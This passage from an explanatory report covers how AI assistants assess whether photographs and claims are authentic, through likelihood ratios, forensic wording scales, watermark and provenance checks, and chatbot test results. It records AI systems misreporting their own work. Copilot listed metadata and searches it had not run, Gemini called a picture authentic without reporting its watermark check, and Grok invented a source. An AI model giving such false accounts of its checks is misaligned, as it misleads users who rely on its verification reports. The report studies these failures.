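The assistant could have reached its 80% through a calculation like this one, which also shows where someone could disagree. For example, someone faking a flood on Mill Street might well have used the newspaper picture as a model. In that case, 5% is too low for the last two categories, and their share of the final answer should be larger.

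Comparing only two explanations can hide the possibility that both are wrong. The search result is 16 times more probable if the photograph is from 2019 than if it was taken this morning, but it could be from neither date. An assistant that weighs only "real photograph" against "AI-generated" has the same problem when someone has edited a real photograph to make the water look higher.

### Clues that overlap

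Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several findings is correct only if the findings are independent within each category. Among synthetic pictures, for instance, those with one flaw must be no more likely than those without it to have the other flaw. Garbled shop signs and garbled number plates are not independent, because a generator that is bad at lettering will tend to produce both.

If the mistakes of Tan and colleagues' four models were independent, all four would miss a synthetic picture about 9.9% of the time. They actually did so 38.8% of the time. Suppose all four pass a photograph that had a 50% chance of being genuine. Assuming independence gives a ratio of about 10 and a 91% probability that the photograph is genuine. The correct ratio is 1 / 0.388, or about 2.6, which gives 72%. One average model alone gives 64%, so the other three add about 8 percentage points instead of 27.

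Negroni and colleagues face the same problem with their five detectors, each of which looks for a different flaw in synthetic speech. They add the logarithms of the ratios, which is the same as multiplying the ratios, and call independence a practical approximation. Independence is more plausible for detectors with different targets than for four chatbots with the same task. The two scores for the Trump picture may overlap a great deal, while the New York Times photograph is a separate kind of evidence.

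### How forensic examiners report evidence

Forensic scientists have a standard way of reporting likelihood ratios. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes set it out in its *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015), intended for nearly sixty laboratories. The Netherlands Forensic Institute had worked this way since 2010, according to its *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015).

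Examiners must consider at least two competing accounts, such as the prosecution's and the defence's. They report how probable the findings are under each account, not how probable the accounts themselves are. The court combines the ratio of these two probabilities with the other evidence and decides how much certainty it needs. Without a second account, an examiner can't assess the strength of the findings. Stock phrases such as "consistent with a real photograph" leave out the second account, and could be equally true of a good fake. In Tan and colleagues' test, GPT-5.1 justified 96% of its "real" verdicts with stock wording of this kind.

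Many examiners express the ratio in words. The table compares ENFSI's example scale with the one for England and Wales in the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026).

| Likelihood ratio | ENFSI: support for the first account | ENFSI: alternative wording | Forensic Science Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | Weak | Slightly more probable | No more probable up to about 3, then slightly more probable |
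| 10–100 | Moderate | More probable | More probable |
| 100–1,000 | Moderately strong | Appreciably more probable | Much more probable |
| 1,000–10,000 | Strong | Much more probable | Very much more probable |
| 10,000–1,000,000 | Very strong | Far more probable | No term |
| Over 1,000,000 | Extremely strong | Exceedingly more probable | No term |

On the regulator's scale, a ratio of either 1.06 or 1.8 would be too low for "I see no signs of AI" to help decide whether the picture is synthetic. A flag with a ratio of 29 would be described as "more probable" if the picture is synthetic than if it is real.

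"Much more probable" means a ratio in the thousands on ENFSI's scale but in the hundreds on the regulator's. The boundaries between categories are also arbitrary, and ENFSI points out that 999 and 1,001 are practically the same. Both bodies want examiners to decide on a ratio before choosing the words, although the regulator lets examiners without structured data use the words alone. The regulator prefers a calculated number where the data are good enough, and forbids deriving a number from a word. It also doubts that a single observation could justify a ratio above 1,000 without a relevant, high-quality set of data.

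### How intelligence analysts report uncertainty

US intelligence analysts follow a different system, which states how probable an event is and then, separately, how good the evidence is. It followed criticism of earlier reports. According to the National Intelligence University, the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was among those that used the language of confidence without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required checks on how analysts express uncertainty, and a directive known as ICD 203 put the requirement into practice in 2007. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gives seven terms:

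| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence depends on the quantity and quality of the sources, the reasoning, and how well the analyst understands the subject. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could confuse the two. They should also explain what causes the uncertainty and, where appropriate, what new information would change it.

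An assistant could follow the same pattern: "This photograph is likely from the 2019 flood. My confidence is low because I found only one small, blurred copy of the earlier picture. A sharper copy could settle it." Stating its confidence would also show whether a fifty-fifty answer rests on strong evidence or none.

The words are still coarse. "Likely" covers odds from about 1.2 to 1 up to 4 to 1, and the Varnley photograph's 80% falls on the border between "likely" and "very likely".

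The two systems also differ in who accounts for the base rate. A forensic examiner leaves it to the court, but an intelligence analyst has to include it because the analyst gives the probability of the event itself. The daughter has no court to do this for her, so if the assistant gives her only a likelihood ratio, she has to supply the base rate and do the multiplication herself.

### How people read the words and numbers

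Most people are bad at updating their beliefs from a likelihood ratio. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 papers in which members of the public, students or legal professionals read forensic conclusions. Many of the experiments asked for people's beliefs before and after they read the expert's conclusion, so the ratio each person had in effect applied could be calculated. When the expert stated a ratio of 1 million, the typical participant's odds often changed by a factor of less than ten.

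People can mistake a verbal description of weak support for evidence of the opposite. In one experiment, participants read that the evidence gave "weak or limited" support to the prosecution's account, and 64% treated it as evidence against that account. The share fell to 32% when participants could see the whole scale, and to 13% when they read a number instead. ENFSI warns about this misreading and wants examiners to add an explanation where it could happen. An assistant that reports "weak evidence of editing" could leave someone more convinced that a photograph is untouched.

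People usually rank the verbal terms in roughly the right order, but they differ widely over what each one means. Strong terms also don't always persuade them. In two studies of fingermark evidence, participants read either that the findings gave "extremely strong" support for the mark being the suspect's or that the likelihood ratio was 5 million. Only 31% of those who saw the words, and about 41% of those who saw the number, agreed that there was more than a 50% chance that the mark was his. A ratio of 5 million leaves the chance below 50% only if it was below about 1 in 5 million before the evidence, so many of those who saw the number must have discounted the expert or misunderstood the figure.

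Stating the likelihood ratio as a number does not solve the problem. In one experiment, people responded about equally to ratios of 5 and 55, and about equally to 550, 5,500 and 550,000. Morrison and colleagues suspect that readers sort ratios into "low" and "high", with the border between 100 and 450. If so, many people would treat a flag with a ratio of 29 much like one with a ratio of 5.

The review found no format that was clearly best. None of the 17 papers tested wording such as "much more probable if A were true than if B were true", which the English regulator has since adopted. Teaching people the method achieved little in a study with videos of expert testimony, where 7 of 232 people who heard an explanation of likelihood ratios updated their beliefs correctly, compared with 2 of 272 who did not. These counts leave out people who began at even odds, because the prosecutor's fallacy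 would have given them the right answer too. An assistant can do the multiplication itself and give the daughter both the resulting probability and the base rate it assumed, so that she can object if she knows that Mill Street floods every winter.

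## What can a watermark or a provenance record establish?

Companies add watermarks and provenance records so that a program can later trace a file without judging how it looks. A positive result can be much stronger evidence than a visual flaw such as a garbled shop sign, which is an accident that a better image generator won't produce. But the result only indicates that a particular company's tool processed the file.

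### How the two signals work

SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, marks an image by changing its pixels too slightly for people to see. In a sound file, the mark is in the frequencies (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Google's public detector reports only whether an image contains a mark, but for video and audio it also shows which segments contain one.

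The mark itself can be very reliable. Rijo cites an October 2025 paper in which DeepMind researchers tested a version of the watermark made for partner companies. Even after the most damaging alterations they tried, the detector found 99.72% of the watermarks and wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked images, a likelihood ratio of nearly 1,000. The next best method found 83.37%. The test did not cover the public detector, which may perform differently.

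Written text is harder to mark. OpenAI uses a secret key to nudge its model's word choices, and a detector checks whether a passage follows the key's pattern more often than it would by chance. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in 69.0% of Spanish samples but only 42.2% of Romanian ones, the best and worst results among the EU's 24 official languages. OpenAI has since strengthened the mark in the weaker languages. Short passages usually contain too few words for a reliable check, so a watermark would rarely help with a forged receipt or a one-paragraph letter.

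A C2PA provenance record, which companies call Content Credentials, is a log of a file's history that can include the date and the device or program that made the file. Each program that changes the file is supposed to update the record and sign it cryptographically, so a checker can tell who vouched for the information and whether someone changed the file or its history without a proper update. Gemini, for instance, shows "Info by Google LLC" when Google signed the record.

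Camera makers and news organisations use C2PA too, so a record can also be evidence that a photograph is authentic. If the neighbour's camera signed the picture of Mill Street this morning and nobody altered it afterwards, the record would support its origin and date. SynthID can't do this, because it marks only what AI tools produce. But a valid C2PA record can't show that the flood in front of the camera was real, or that a caption someone added later is true.

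A faulty record is harder to interpret. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* lists several reasons why Gemini may call a record invalid: someone may have tampered with it, or it may come from a product that Gemini doesn't support or an app with a bug. "Invalid credentials" is therefore a reason to look further and should not count as a finding of forgery.

### A missing signal is weak evidence

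In July 2026, a picture spread on Reddit and X that appeared to show US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, covered in tubes. McConnell had gone into hospital in June and hardly appeared in public since, so the picture was plausible. Fact-checkers at Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it, as eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) reported. TNW's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reported that the mark had survived screenshots and reposts across platforms.

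Watermarks work well in this kind of case. People were sharing the picture as a photograph of a real scene, and the watermark gave a strong reason to reject it without searching for an original, which a wholly generated picture wouldn't have. It was not evidence about McConnell's health. If the hoaxer had used a generator that adds no watermark, Snopes would have found no watermark, but the picture would have been just as false.

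Many generators add no mark, or add one that only their own company's detector can read. Google opened its SynthID detector to the public on October 7, 2026. It recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, and Apple's are to follow (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). At that time, Gemini still recognised only Google's marks, and OpenAI's checking page only OpenAI's. When a reviewer gave OpenAI's page a portrait made with Gemini, the page could not confirm the portrait's origin (iGeeksBlog, *I tested OpenAI's image verification tool with ChatGPT and Gemini images*). Meta and TikTok have launched separate detectors for their own tools, according to a European Broadcasting Union survey (EBU, 2026). Pictures made before a company introduced its watermark have no mark, and ordinary compression or editing can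 weaken a mark until the detector misses it.

Suppose that 40% of synthetic flood pictures carry a mark that Google's detector would find (an invented figure). The detector would find no mark in the other 60%, or in nearly all genuine photographs. That result would then be about 1.7 times as probable for a genuine photograph as for a synthetic one, so it would raise the probability that a picture is genuine from 50% to about 63%. It would not show whether a genuine photograph of Mill Street was taken this morning or in 2019.

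### "Made or edited" covers too much

A positive result may not show whether AI generated a whole picture or only altered a photograph, which was also the ambiguity with the Thai police picture. Since February 2025, Google Photos has put the same SynthID watermark on photographs edited with one of its AI features as Google's image generators put on the pictures they create. Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) adds that some edits are too small to mark, such as a new colour for a small flower in the background.

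After a march in London on 16 May, people shared a picture of a huge crowd as a photograph of the event. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn't show last weekend's Unite the Kingdom march* found a SynthID mark, which showed that Google's AI had "either made or edited" the picture. The mark did not establish whether such a crowd had ever existed. However, an earlier copy had been online since at least February, so the picture could not show the May march.

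John Swinney, the leader of the Scottish National Party, shared a picture with a smaller change. It showed a genuine press call in Edinburgh, but the billboard looked brighter than in agency photographs, and people noticed garbled lettering on the signs. Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* reports that the party said it had enhanced a billboard obscured by sunlight and that the people in the picture were "100% real". The party did not directly say whether it had used AI. If it had used a tool that adds a watermark, the detector could have given the same result for this picture as for one with an invented crowd.

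Two weeks after the public launch, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation. Full Fact was right to be cautious in calling the images "apparently real", because a politician can deny using AI without knowing that an aide tidied up the photograph with an AI tool. The detector could also have been wrong. Google acknowledges in its guidance that the detector can, in very rare cases, find a watermark where there is none. The result "made or edited" doesn't show which explanation is correct. If the result identified the changed area, the politician's staff could at least compare that area with the original file.

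Rare errors also add up. Google says its products receive a million verification requests a day, according to Rijo. If none of those files had watermarks and the 0.1% false alarm rate from DeepMind's test applied, the tools would wrongly flag about 1,000 files a day. One of those errors could lead people to wrongly accuse a politician of faking a photograph, even if the tools were right about the other 999,000 files.

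### When a chatbot reports the result

Many people use the detector through Gemini, which runs the check and then describes the result in its own words. This can introduce further errors.

In January 2026, the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, had posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* recounts how its reporters asked Gemini three times to check the White House version for SynthID:

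1. Gemini answered that Google's AI had likely generated or modified the picture, and The Intercept published a story on that basis.
2. In the next test, Gemini did not mention SynthID. It called the picture "an authentic photograph" and described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic.
3. Less than an hour later, Gemini answered that, based on SynthID, Google's AI had not made the picture, though another company's might have.

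Google's staff could not reproduce the first answer and did not explain the discrepancy. The first answer may have been a false positive, or the third a false negative, and the reporters had no other easy way to run the check. The second answer failed in a different way, because Gemini described the picture as authentic without reporting a watermark result. The evidence that the picture was altered didn't depend on the watermark. Noem's version was available for comparison, and Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was there, said that Levy Armstrong had not been crying.

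In *Warning*, an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Schenk described a more consistent fault. He opened four chats with Gemini and uploaded a genuine item and an AI-generated one to each, varying the order and asking about SynthID each time. In all four, Gemini repeated its answer about the first file when he asked about the second. It could therefore fail to flag an AI-generated photograph uploaded after a genuine one, or wrongly flag a genuine video uploaded after an AI-generated one. Schenk's colleagues reproduced the fault with other files. On July 16, 2026, Google told Lead Stories that it had fixed the problem, and Lead Stories' tests appeared to confirm this.

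Schenk suspected that the chatbot was mixing up which result to return. That doesn't easily explain the January case, where Gemini's first answer gave different results for different files in the same chat. Both cases show why DeepMind's accuracy figures don't apply to a chatbot's answers. The figures measure how often the detector finds a mark, but a person asking Gemini also depends on the chatbot to run the detector, keep the files separate and report the result accurately. Such mistakes would be easier to spot if the assistant displayed the detector's result for each named file, separately from its own interpretation.

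### How the tools word their results

Google and OpenAI describe similar findings in noticeably different terms. The table paraphrases their guidance from late 2026.

| Tool | Signal found | No signal found | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's public SynthID detector | An AI model that uses SynthID likely made or edited the file | There is no confident signal, which does not entirely rule out AI | No separate result |
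| Gemini | Google's AI made or edited all or part of the item | Google's AI did not make or edit the item, but another company's might have | There was too little detail to hold a mark, or the edit was probably too small |
| OpenAI's checking page | An OpenAI tool likely processed the file | The page found no OpenAI signal, but an OpenAI tool may still have processed the file | No separate result |

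Gemini's negative result is too firm. Google's help page says a watermark can become undetectable after many alterations, so a failure to find one can't establish that Google's AI played no part. The public detector's negative result is worded better because it states only what the check found. Its positive results can still be overstated. A launch image reproduced in GadgetBond's *Google opens SynthID Detector to everyone* (2026) reads "This media was made with Google AI", though Google's AI may only have edited the media.

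OpenAI has started to describe these signals more cautiously. In August 2026, its help page still said that a signal meant the content was "generated by, or exported from" its tools, which could lead someone to conclude that AI had invented the whole picture. In its newer guidance, OpenAI uses "processed" and warns that a signal alone does not show "whether, or to what extent" its tools generated or edited the content. It also warns that a signal doesn't confirm that the content is accurate or in its correct context. If the Varnley picture carried such a signal, an assistant could tell the daughter that an OpenAI tool had probably processed it, and that the tool might have invented the street, raised the water level or only sharpened the photograph.

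### Records with finer labels

A provenance record can distinguish between some of these possibilities. Google Messages began showing Content Credentials in September 2026. Sood (2026) stresses in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* that the feature shows a file's history and doesn't judge whether the file is real or fake. According to Ammon News' *Google Messages could soon get a sniffer tool* (2026), code from a test version contained separate labels for media made with AI, media with some AI-made parts, and camera recordings without software adjustments.

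These labels resemble the digital source types that C2PA records can include, which are defined by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. "Digital capture" means a camera recorded the content, "trained algorithmic media" means an AI model generated it, and "composite with trained algorithmic media" means it combines AI-generated elements with other material. The neighbour's photograph, the invented street and the photograph with AI-raised water would each get a different type. The 2019 photograph with today's date would still be a digital capture, because the types describe how a picture was made, not how it was later captioned.

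European law puts less weight on the distinction between generated and edited content. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to make the output of their generative systems detectable as "artificially generated or manipulated", and people who publish deepfakes to disclose them in similar terms. The rules took effect on August 2, 2026. The marking duty exempts tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied, so it is narrower than the EBU's description of the rules as covering all AI-generated or modified content. Brightening a billboard, for example, might need no mark. When an edit isn't exempt, Article 50 itself allows a company to use the same mark for an image of a real street with the water raised as for an image of a street that never existed.

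## How accurately do AI systems judge authenticity today?

When a file carries no watermark or provenance record, an assistant has to judge it by how it looks and what a search turns up. Chatbots have done badly at this in tests that imitate everyday use. Newer models do much better on some narrow tasks, but some accept most fakes as genuine and others reject most genuine pictures.

### Chatbots tested as people use them

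*AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) describes one of the simplest tests, run by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. Its analysts used OpenAI's video generator Sora to make 20 videos, each illustrating a false claim. They made a second version of each video by removing Sora's moving logo with a free online tool. They then uploaded both versions to Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini and asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated", which gave 40 answers per chatbot for each version.

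| Chatbot | Missed with the logo removed | Missed with the logo visible | Told the user it could not detect AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% | 10% |

Even the logo did not always help. Grok attributed one marked video, about fighter jets, to "Sora News", which doesn't exist.

The failure rates include answers in which a chatbot declined to judge, so "I can't tell" counts the same as "this is real", even though it is a much better answer. Because every video was fake, the test doesn't measure how often chatbots mistake real videos for AI-generated ones. A chatbot that called every video AI-generated would have scored perfectly.

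OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated, which makes it harder to excuse how rarely ChatGPT warned users. Google replied that Gemini's check covered only content from Google's own AI. In a small extra test, Gemini identified all five pictures from Google's Nano Banana Pro generator after NewsGuard removed their watermarks, though the hidden SynthID watermark may have survived.

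The Tow Center's test used ten genuine press photographs, so it shows the opposite error, calling real images fake. CJR reports that each of the seven chatbots called at least one photograph AI-generated. The older of the two ChatGPT models tested, o4-mini-high, did worst, rejecting six. Some chatbots were given both a downloaded photograph and a screenshot of it, and called one real and the other AI-generated, so those judgements can't have rested on what the photograph shows. Ten photographs are too few to give a reliable false alarm rate, and the models date from mid-2025.

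Full Fact began a longer trial in February 2026. Shortly before publishing a fact check, its reporters put a neutral question about the claim to three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro), ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4. The reporters recorded 39 major errors in five months, but Full Fact doesn't say how many questions they asked, so the error rate is unknown.

The list of errors is still informative. It has 33 entries from before publication, and 27 of those concern pictures or video:

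- In 16 cases, at least one model accepted a synthetic, edited or fictional scene as real. Three of the five models did so with a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window.
- In ten cases, models gave the wrong place, date or event for a recording. Grok, for example, placed a Saudi fire in Tel Aviv.
- In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro called genuine footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated.

Full Fact mostly asks about claims that turn out to be false, so there were few chances for false alarms. Several wrong answers improved after its articles went online, and some chatbots cited those articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro continued to call the market fire AI-generated.

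Both companies that replied objected to the method. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used a developer interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT app, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the image and video files. The second objection is serious because a model that can't open the link can't examine the picture, so the test measures only its ability to search. Google called the Gemini models out of date and said that its own retest on the Gemini website had "consistently debunked" the same claims. That retest is less persuasive because Google ran it after Full Fact got in touch, by which time Gemini could find the published fact checks. Someone who asks in the first hour after a picture appears has no such article to rely on.

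### Real events that a chatbot calls false

An assistant can also reject a real event because it is too recent. On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about the capture hours later, and ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also denied it and suggested that any such reports came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

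Part of the explanation is the *training cut-off*, the date after which a model has no new training data. The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a cut-off of September 2024, so its training data would contain no report of a capture in 2026 whether or not the capture happened. Under Bayes' rule, this absence of reports has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate of whether the capture happened, but ChatGPT treated it as disproof.

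Wired called such answers expected behaviour. The Tow Center disagreed, because ChatGPT answered the same question correctly two days later by searching the web, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between. Because searching is slow and expensive, chatbots use an automatic routing step to estimate whether a question needs it, and in this case the estimate was apparently wrong. On this account, the model lacked the information because of its training cut-off and answered anyway because it didn't run a search.

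The Maduro question was about a text claim, but the same failure could lead an assistant to reject a genuine photograph of a new event. In March 2026, after a fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station, Grok insisted that a real photograph of the fire was AI-generated, according to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026). The cause of that mistake is unknown and may be unrelated to the cut-off.

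Current news can mislead a chatbot in the other direction. In June 2025, people shared an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing after a supposed Iranian strike on Tel Aviv. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes how Grok repeatedly called the video real and cited live reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. The reports were accurate, but they were about the war, not the video. If a search confirmed flooding in Varnley, the daughter would learn what she most wants to know, but the result would be just as weak a reason to call the photograph of Mill Street authentic.

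### Newer models on a narrow task

AI systems improved quickly during 2026, at least at judging faces. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 198 portraits. A third were genuine photographs, and the rest were AI versions of the same people. In an earlier study, 1,667 adults had judged portraits from the same set. The best of the 14 models tested in June matched adults in their twenties and thirties. A month later, GPT-5.6 Sol clearly beat that age group.

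| Judge | Genuine portraits called AI | AI portraits called genuine | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% | 12.9% | 92.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 22.7% | 0% | 88.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.2% | 3.8% | 64.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.5% | 81.8% | 58.3% |
| Adults of all ages | 14.3% | 15.3% | 85% |

The first two models have similar overall scores, but the same verdict can be stronger evidence from one than from the other. A "genuine" verdict from Claude Fable 5 is strong evidence because the model missed none of the 132 AI portraits. Its "AI" verdict is weaker, with a likelihood ratio of only about 4.4, because it rejected 15 of the 66 genuine portraits. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected just one genuine portrait, so its "AI" verdict is much stronger evidence than Claude Fable 5's. Its "genuine" verdict is somewhat weaker. A user who sees only a yes-or-no answer can't tell which kind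 of error the model tends to make.

The answers were also unstable. Each model saw four labelled examples before judging. Kim and colleagues ran the test six times with different examples, and on average about a quarter of the portraits received a different answer at least once. Claude Fable 5 was the steadiest model, with changed answers on 11.4% of the portraits.

These fakes were also easier to detect than many that people will now see, because the AI portraits came from generators available in July 2025. *Beyond Generation* (2026) tested six models on AI-generated faces from several generators, and on average they caught only 50.4% of the faces made by Gemini 3. The paper treats this as chance level, but that is right only if the models also labelled about half of all genuine faces as fake.

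No published test of this kind appears to cover the latest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The jump between June and July 2026 is a good reason not to assume that they fail as often as the chatbots in NewsGuard's test. But deciding whether a portrait is real or AI-generated is much simpler than judging a flood photograph with a caption.

### Judging whether the scene is true

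EviLens, the collection of images that Wang and colleagues built, comes closer to what the daughter wants to know. A system sees one image without a caption and must decide whether the situation in it has factual support, however somebody made the image. The October 2026 test used 1,527 images, of which 377 were true in this sense and 1,150 false. The false ones contain errors of twelve types, which fall into three families:

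- **Event and relation:** for example, two real people at a meeting that never took place.
- **Attribute and detail:** for example, a wrong number on a scoreboard or a wrong logo.
- **Context:** for example, a wrong city or year that is visible in the image.

Each model first judged the images directly. Some models then judged them again as agents, using a system called EviScene. An agent writes down what it still needs to find out, uses one tool and reads the result. It repeats this up to 24 times, then gives a verdict and cites its evidence. The tools can zoom in on part of the image, read text, search the web, find similar pictures, open pages and compare the image with a reference photograph. Wang and colleagues blocked fact-checking websites so that an agent couldn't look up the answer.

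Another model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, then checked each answer against private reference material. An answer passed the stricter test only if the verdict was right and the explanation gave sufficient grounds for it.

| Model | Method | True images accepted | False images rejected | Balanced accuracy | Right, with sufficient grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Direct | 79.6% | 72.2% | 75.9% | 3.7% |
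| GPT-5.5 | Agent | 83.8% | 72.4% | 78.1% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Direct | 71.6% | 79.7% | 75.6% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Agent | 84.4% | 78.8% | 81.6% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Direct | 28.7% | 96.5% | 62.6% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Agent | 29.7% | 95.1% | 62.4% | 32.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Direct | 69.8% | 74.6% | 72.2% | 6.8% |
| GLM-4.6V | Direct | 95.5% | 24.4% | 60.0% | 3.0% |
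| Qwen3.5-9B, with extra training | Agent | 80.1% | 78.0% | 79.1% | 52.3% |

Searching improved GPT-5.5's reasons far more than its verdicts. Even with search, about a quarter of its verdicts were wrong, and a third of the correct ones lacked adequate support. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that Wang and colleagues had trained on thousands of reviewed investigations, performed best on evidence. Without web search, its share of well-supported correct answers fell from 52.3% to 35.9%. Removing image search or the tools for reading and comparing sources also hurt its performance, but by less.

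Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected more than 70% of the true images, and searching barely changed this. Its "false" verdict is therefore almost no evidence that an image is false, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.35, while its rare "true" verdict has a ratio of about 8. GLM-4.6V accepted nearly everything, so only its rejections provide much information. Gemini may have treated "AI-generated" as meaning "false". Of the 377 true images in the test, 233 were synthetic pictures of real situations, and a model that rejected every synthetic picture would misjudge all of them. Wang and colleagues don't report Gemini's results for synthetic and photographic images separately, so this explanation is a guess.

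The figures may not carry over to everyday use. Only 145 of the 1,150 false images had circulated online, and the researchers made the other 1,005 with image generators. An assistant with access to fact-checking sites would probably do better on a rumour that somebody had already checked, but on a new one it would be in much the same position as these agents. Gemini 3.7 Flash also graded its own answers. Its evidence score was narrowly the highest of the eleven models that judged directly, but as an agent it scored below GPT-5.5 and the trained Qwen model.

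### Finding an edit

The Varnley insurer would not learn from the answer "fake" alone whether someone had raised the water. To give that detail, a model has to recognise that a picture is a real photograph with one part changed, and modern editing tools make this difficult. Older methods paste or paint over part of a photograph and leave traces around the join. A tool such as Google's Nano Banana takes an instruction like "remove the sign" and regenerates the whole picture, so there may be no join to find.

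Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Edit*, tested detectors on 1,950 such edits and 1,950 genuine photographs. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen edited picture a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%. No existing detector scored above 58%, whether it was a specialised forensic program or a general model such as Qwen3-VL-8B. The main test used only models that anyone can download, so its results don't cover GPT, Claude or Gemini. However, all 24 systems in the test by Yu and colleagues failed on the photograph with the parked vehicles removed, which gives some reason to doubt that those models would have done well.

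Forensic detectors trained on one image-editing tool's output did much worse on another's. After training on Nano Banana's edits, three forensic detectors scored between 98.7% and 100%, and a small language model scored 93.1%. When another tool, Qwen-Image-Edit, carried out the same instructions on the same photographs, the forensic detectors' scores fell to between 41% and 70%.

Nguyen and colleagues worked out why by making two hybrids of each edited picture:

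1. They pasted only the changed patch into the original photograph. This picture contains the whole edit, but Nano Banana had not touched the rest of it.
2. They put the original content back into the edited picture. This one contains no edit at all, but Nano Banana had reprocessed everything around the patch.

The detectors rated the second hybrid as more suspicious. TruFor, one of the forensic programs, distinguished it from the original photograph with an AUC of 82.4%, compared with 71.9% for the first. TruFor had mainly learned to detect the editing tool rather than the edit. In the Varnley case, it might rate a photograph that had passed through Nano Banana unchanged as more suspicious than one with a patch of false water. Watermarks have the same "made or edited" problem. The detectors may even have learned partly to detect the SynthID watermark in Nano Banana's output, but Nguyen and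 colleagues couldn't determine whether they had.

They also had their small model classify the probable purpose of an edit, such as decoration, humour or misinformation. For kinds of edit included in its training data, its answers matched the reference label 64.2% of the time, compared with 58.6% for always answering "harmless decoration". For new kinds of edit, its answers matched 51.2% of the time, compared with 79.2% for that constant answer. Fact-checkers' categories that depend on an intention to mislead are therefore a poor choice for a model that is given only the picture.

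### Finding the true date and place

Detecting a false caption takes different skills, since the picture itself may be flawless. Collections of captioned pictures for testing this include AVerImaTeC, which has 1,297 claims that combine an image with text, and the much larger VeriTaS, by Rothermel and colleagues. Both give a system the caption, which it can use to start a search, while EviLens gives it only the image. The daughter's question is closer to the captioned form, because "Mill Street, Varnley, this morning" contains a place and a time to check.

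In a Tow Center test, chatbots had to identify the place, date and photographer of photographs shown without captions. Only 14 of 280 answers got all three right, according to CJR. GPT-5 did best, with just over a quarter of its answers right, and it sometimes appeared to run a true reverse image search. The chatbots were best at identifying places, then dates, then photographers.

Many of the errors came from chatbots searching for a description of the picture instead of the picture itself. One ChatGPT model mistook a house damaged by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco for one in Ukraine, because "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits both. Most of the chatbots mistook Pope Leo for an earlier pope and then gave a date to match. Copilot produced a long technical report on a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar, but it listed metadata the file didn't contain and searches it hadn't run,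 and concluded that the picture showed a cathedral in Moscow.

Reverse image search suits an old photograph of Mill Street if a newspaper once published it. If nobody published it, a chatbot that reasons from shop signs and number plates might identify the town but would have little chance of identifying the year.

### Grading claims on a six-point scale

The largest test of fine grades used text. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to reproduce PolitiFact's six grades for more than 6,000 statements. The models were from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and dated from 2024 and early 2025.

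The main measure is macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the six grades. Each grade's F1 score combines how often the model is right when it gives that grade with the share of statements deserving that grade that receive it. A perfect score is 1. For the results in the last two columns, the model also received six summaries of PolitiFact articles from a database.

| Model | On its own | With web search | With PolitiFact summaries | With both |
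|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
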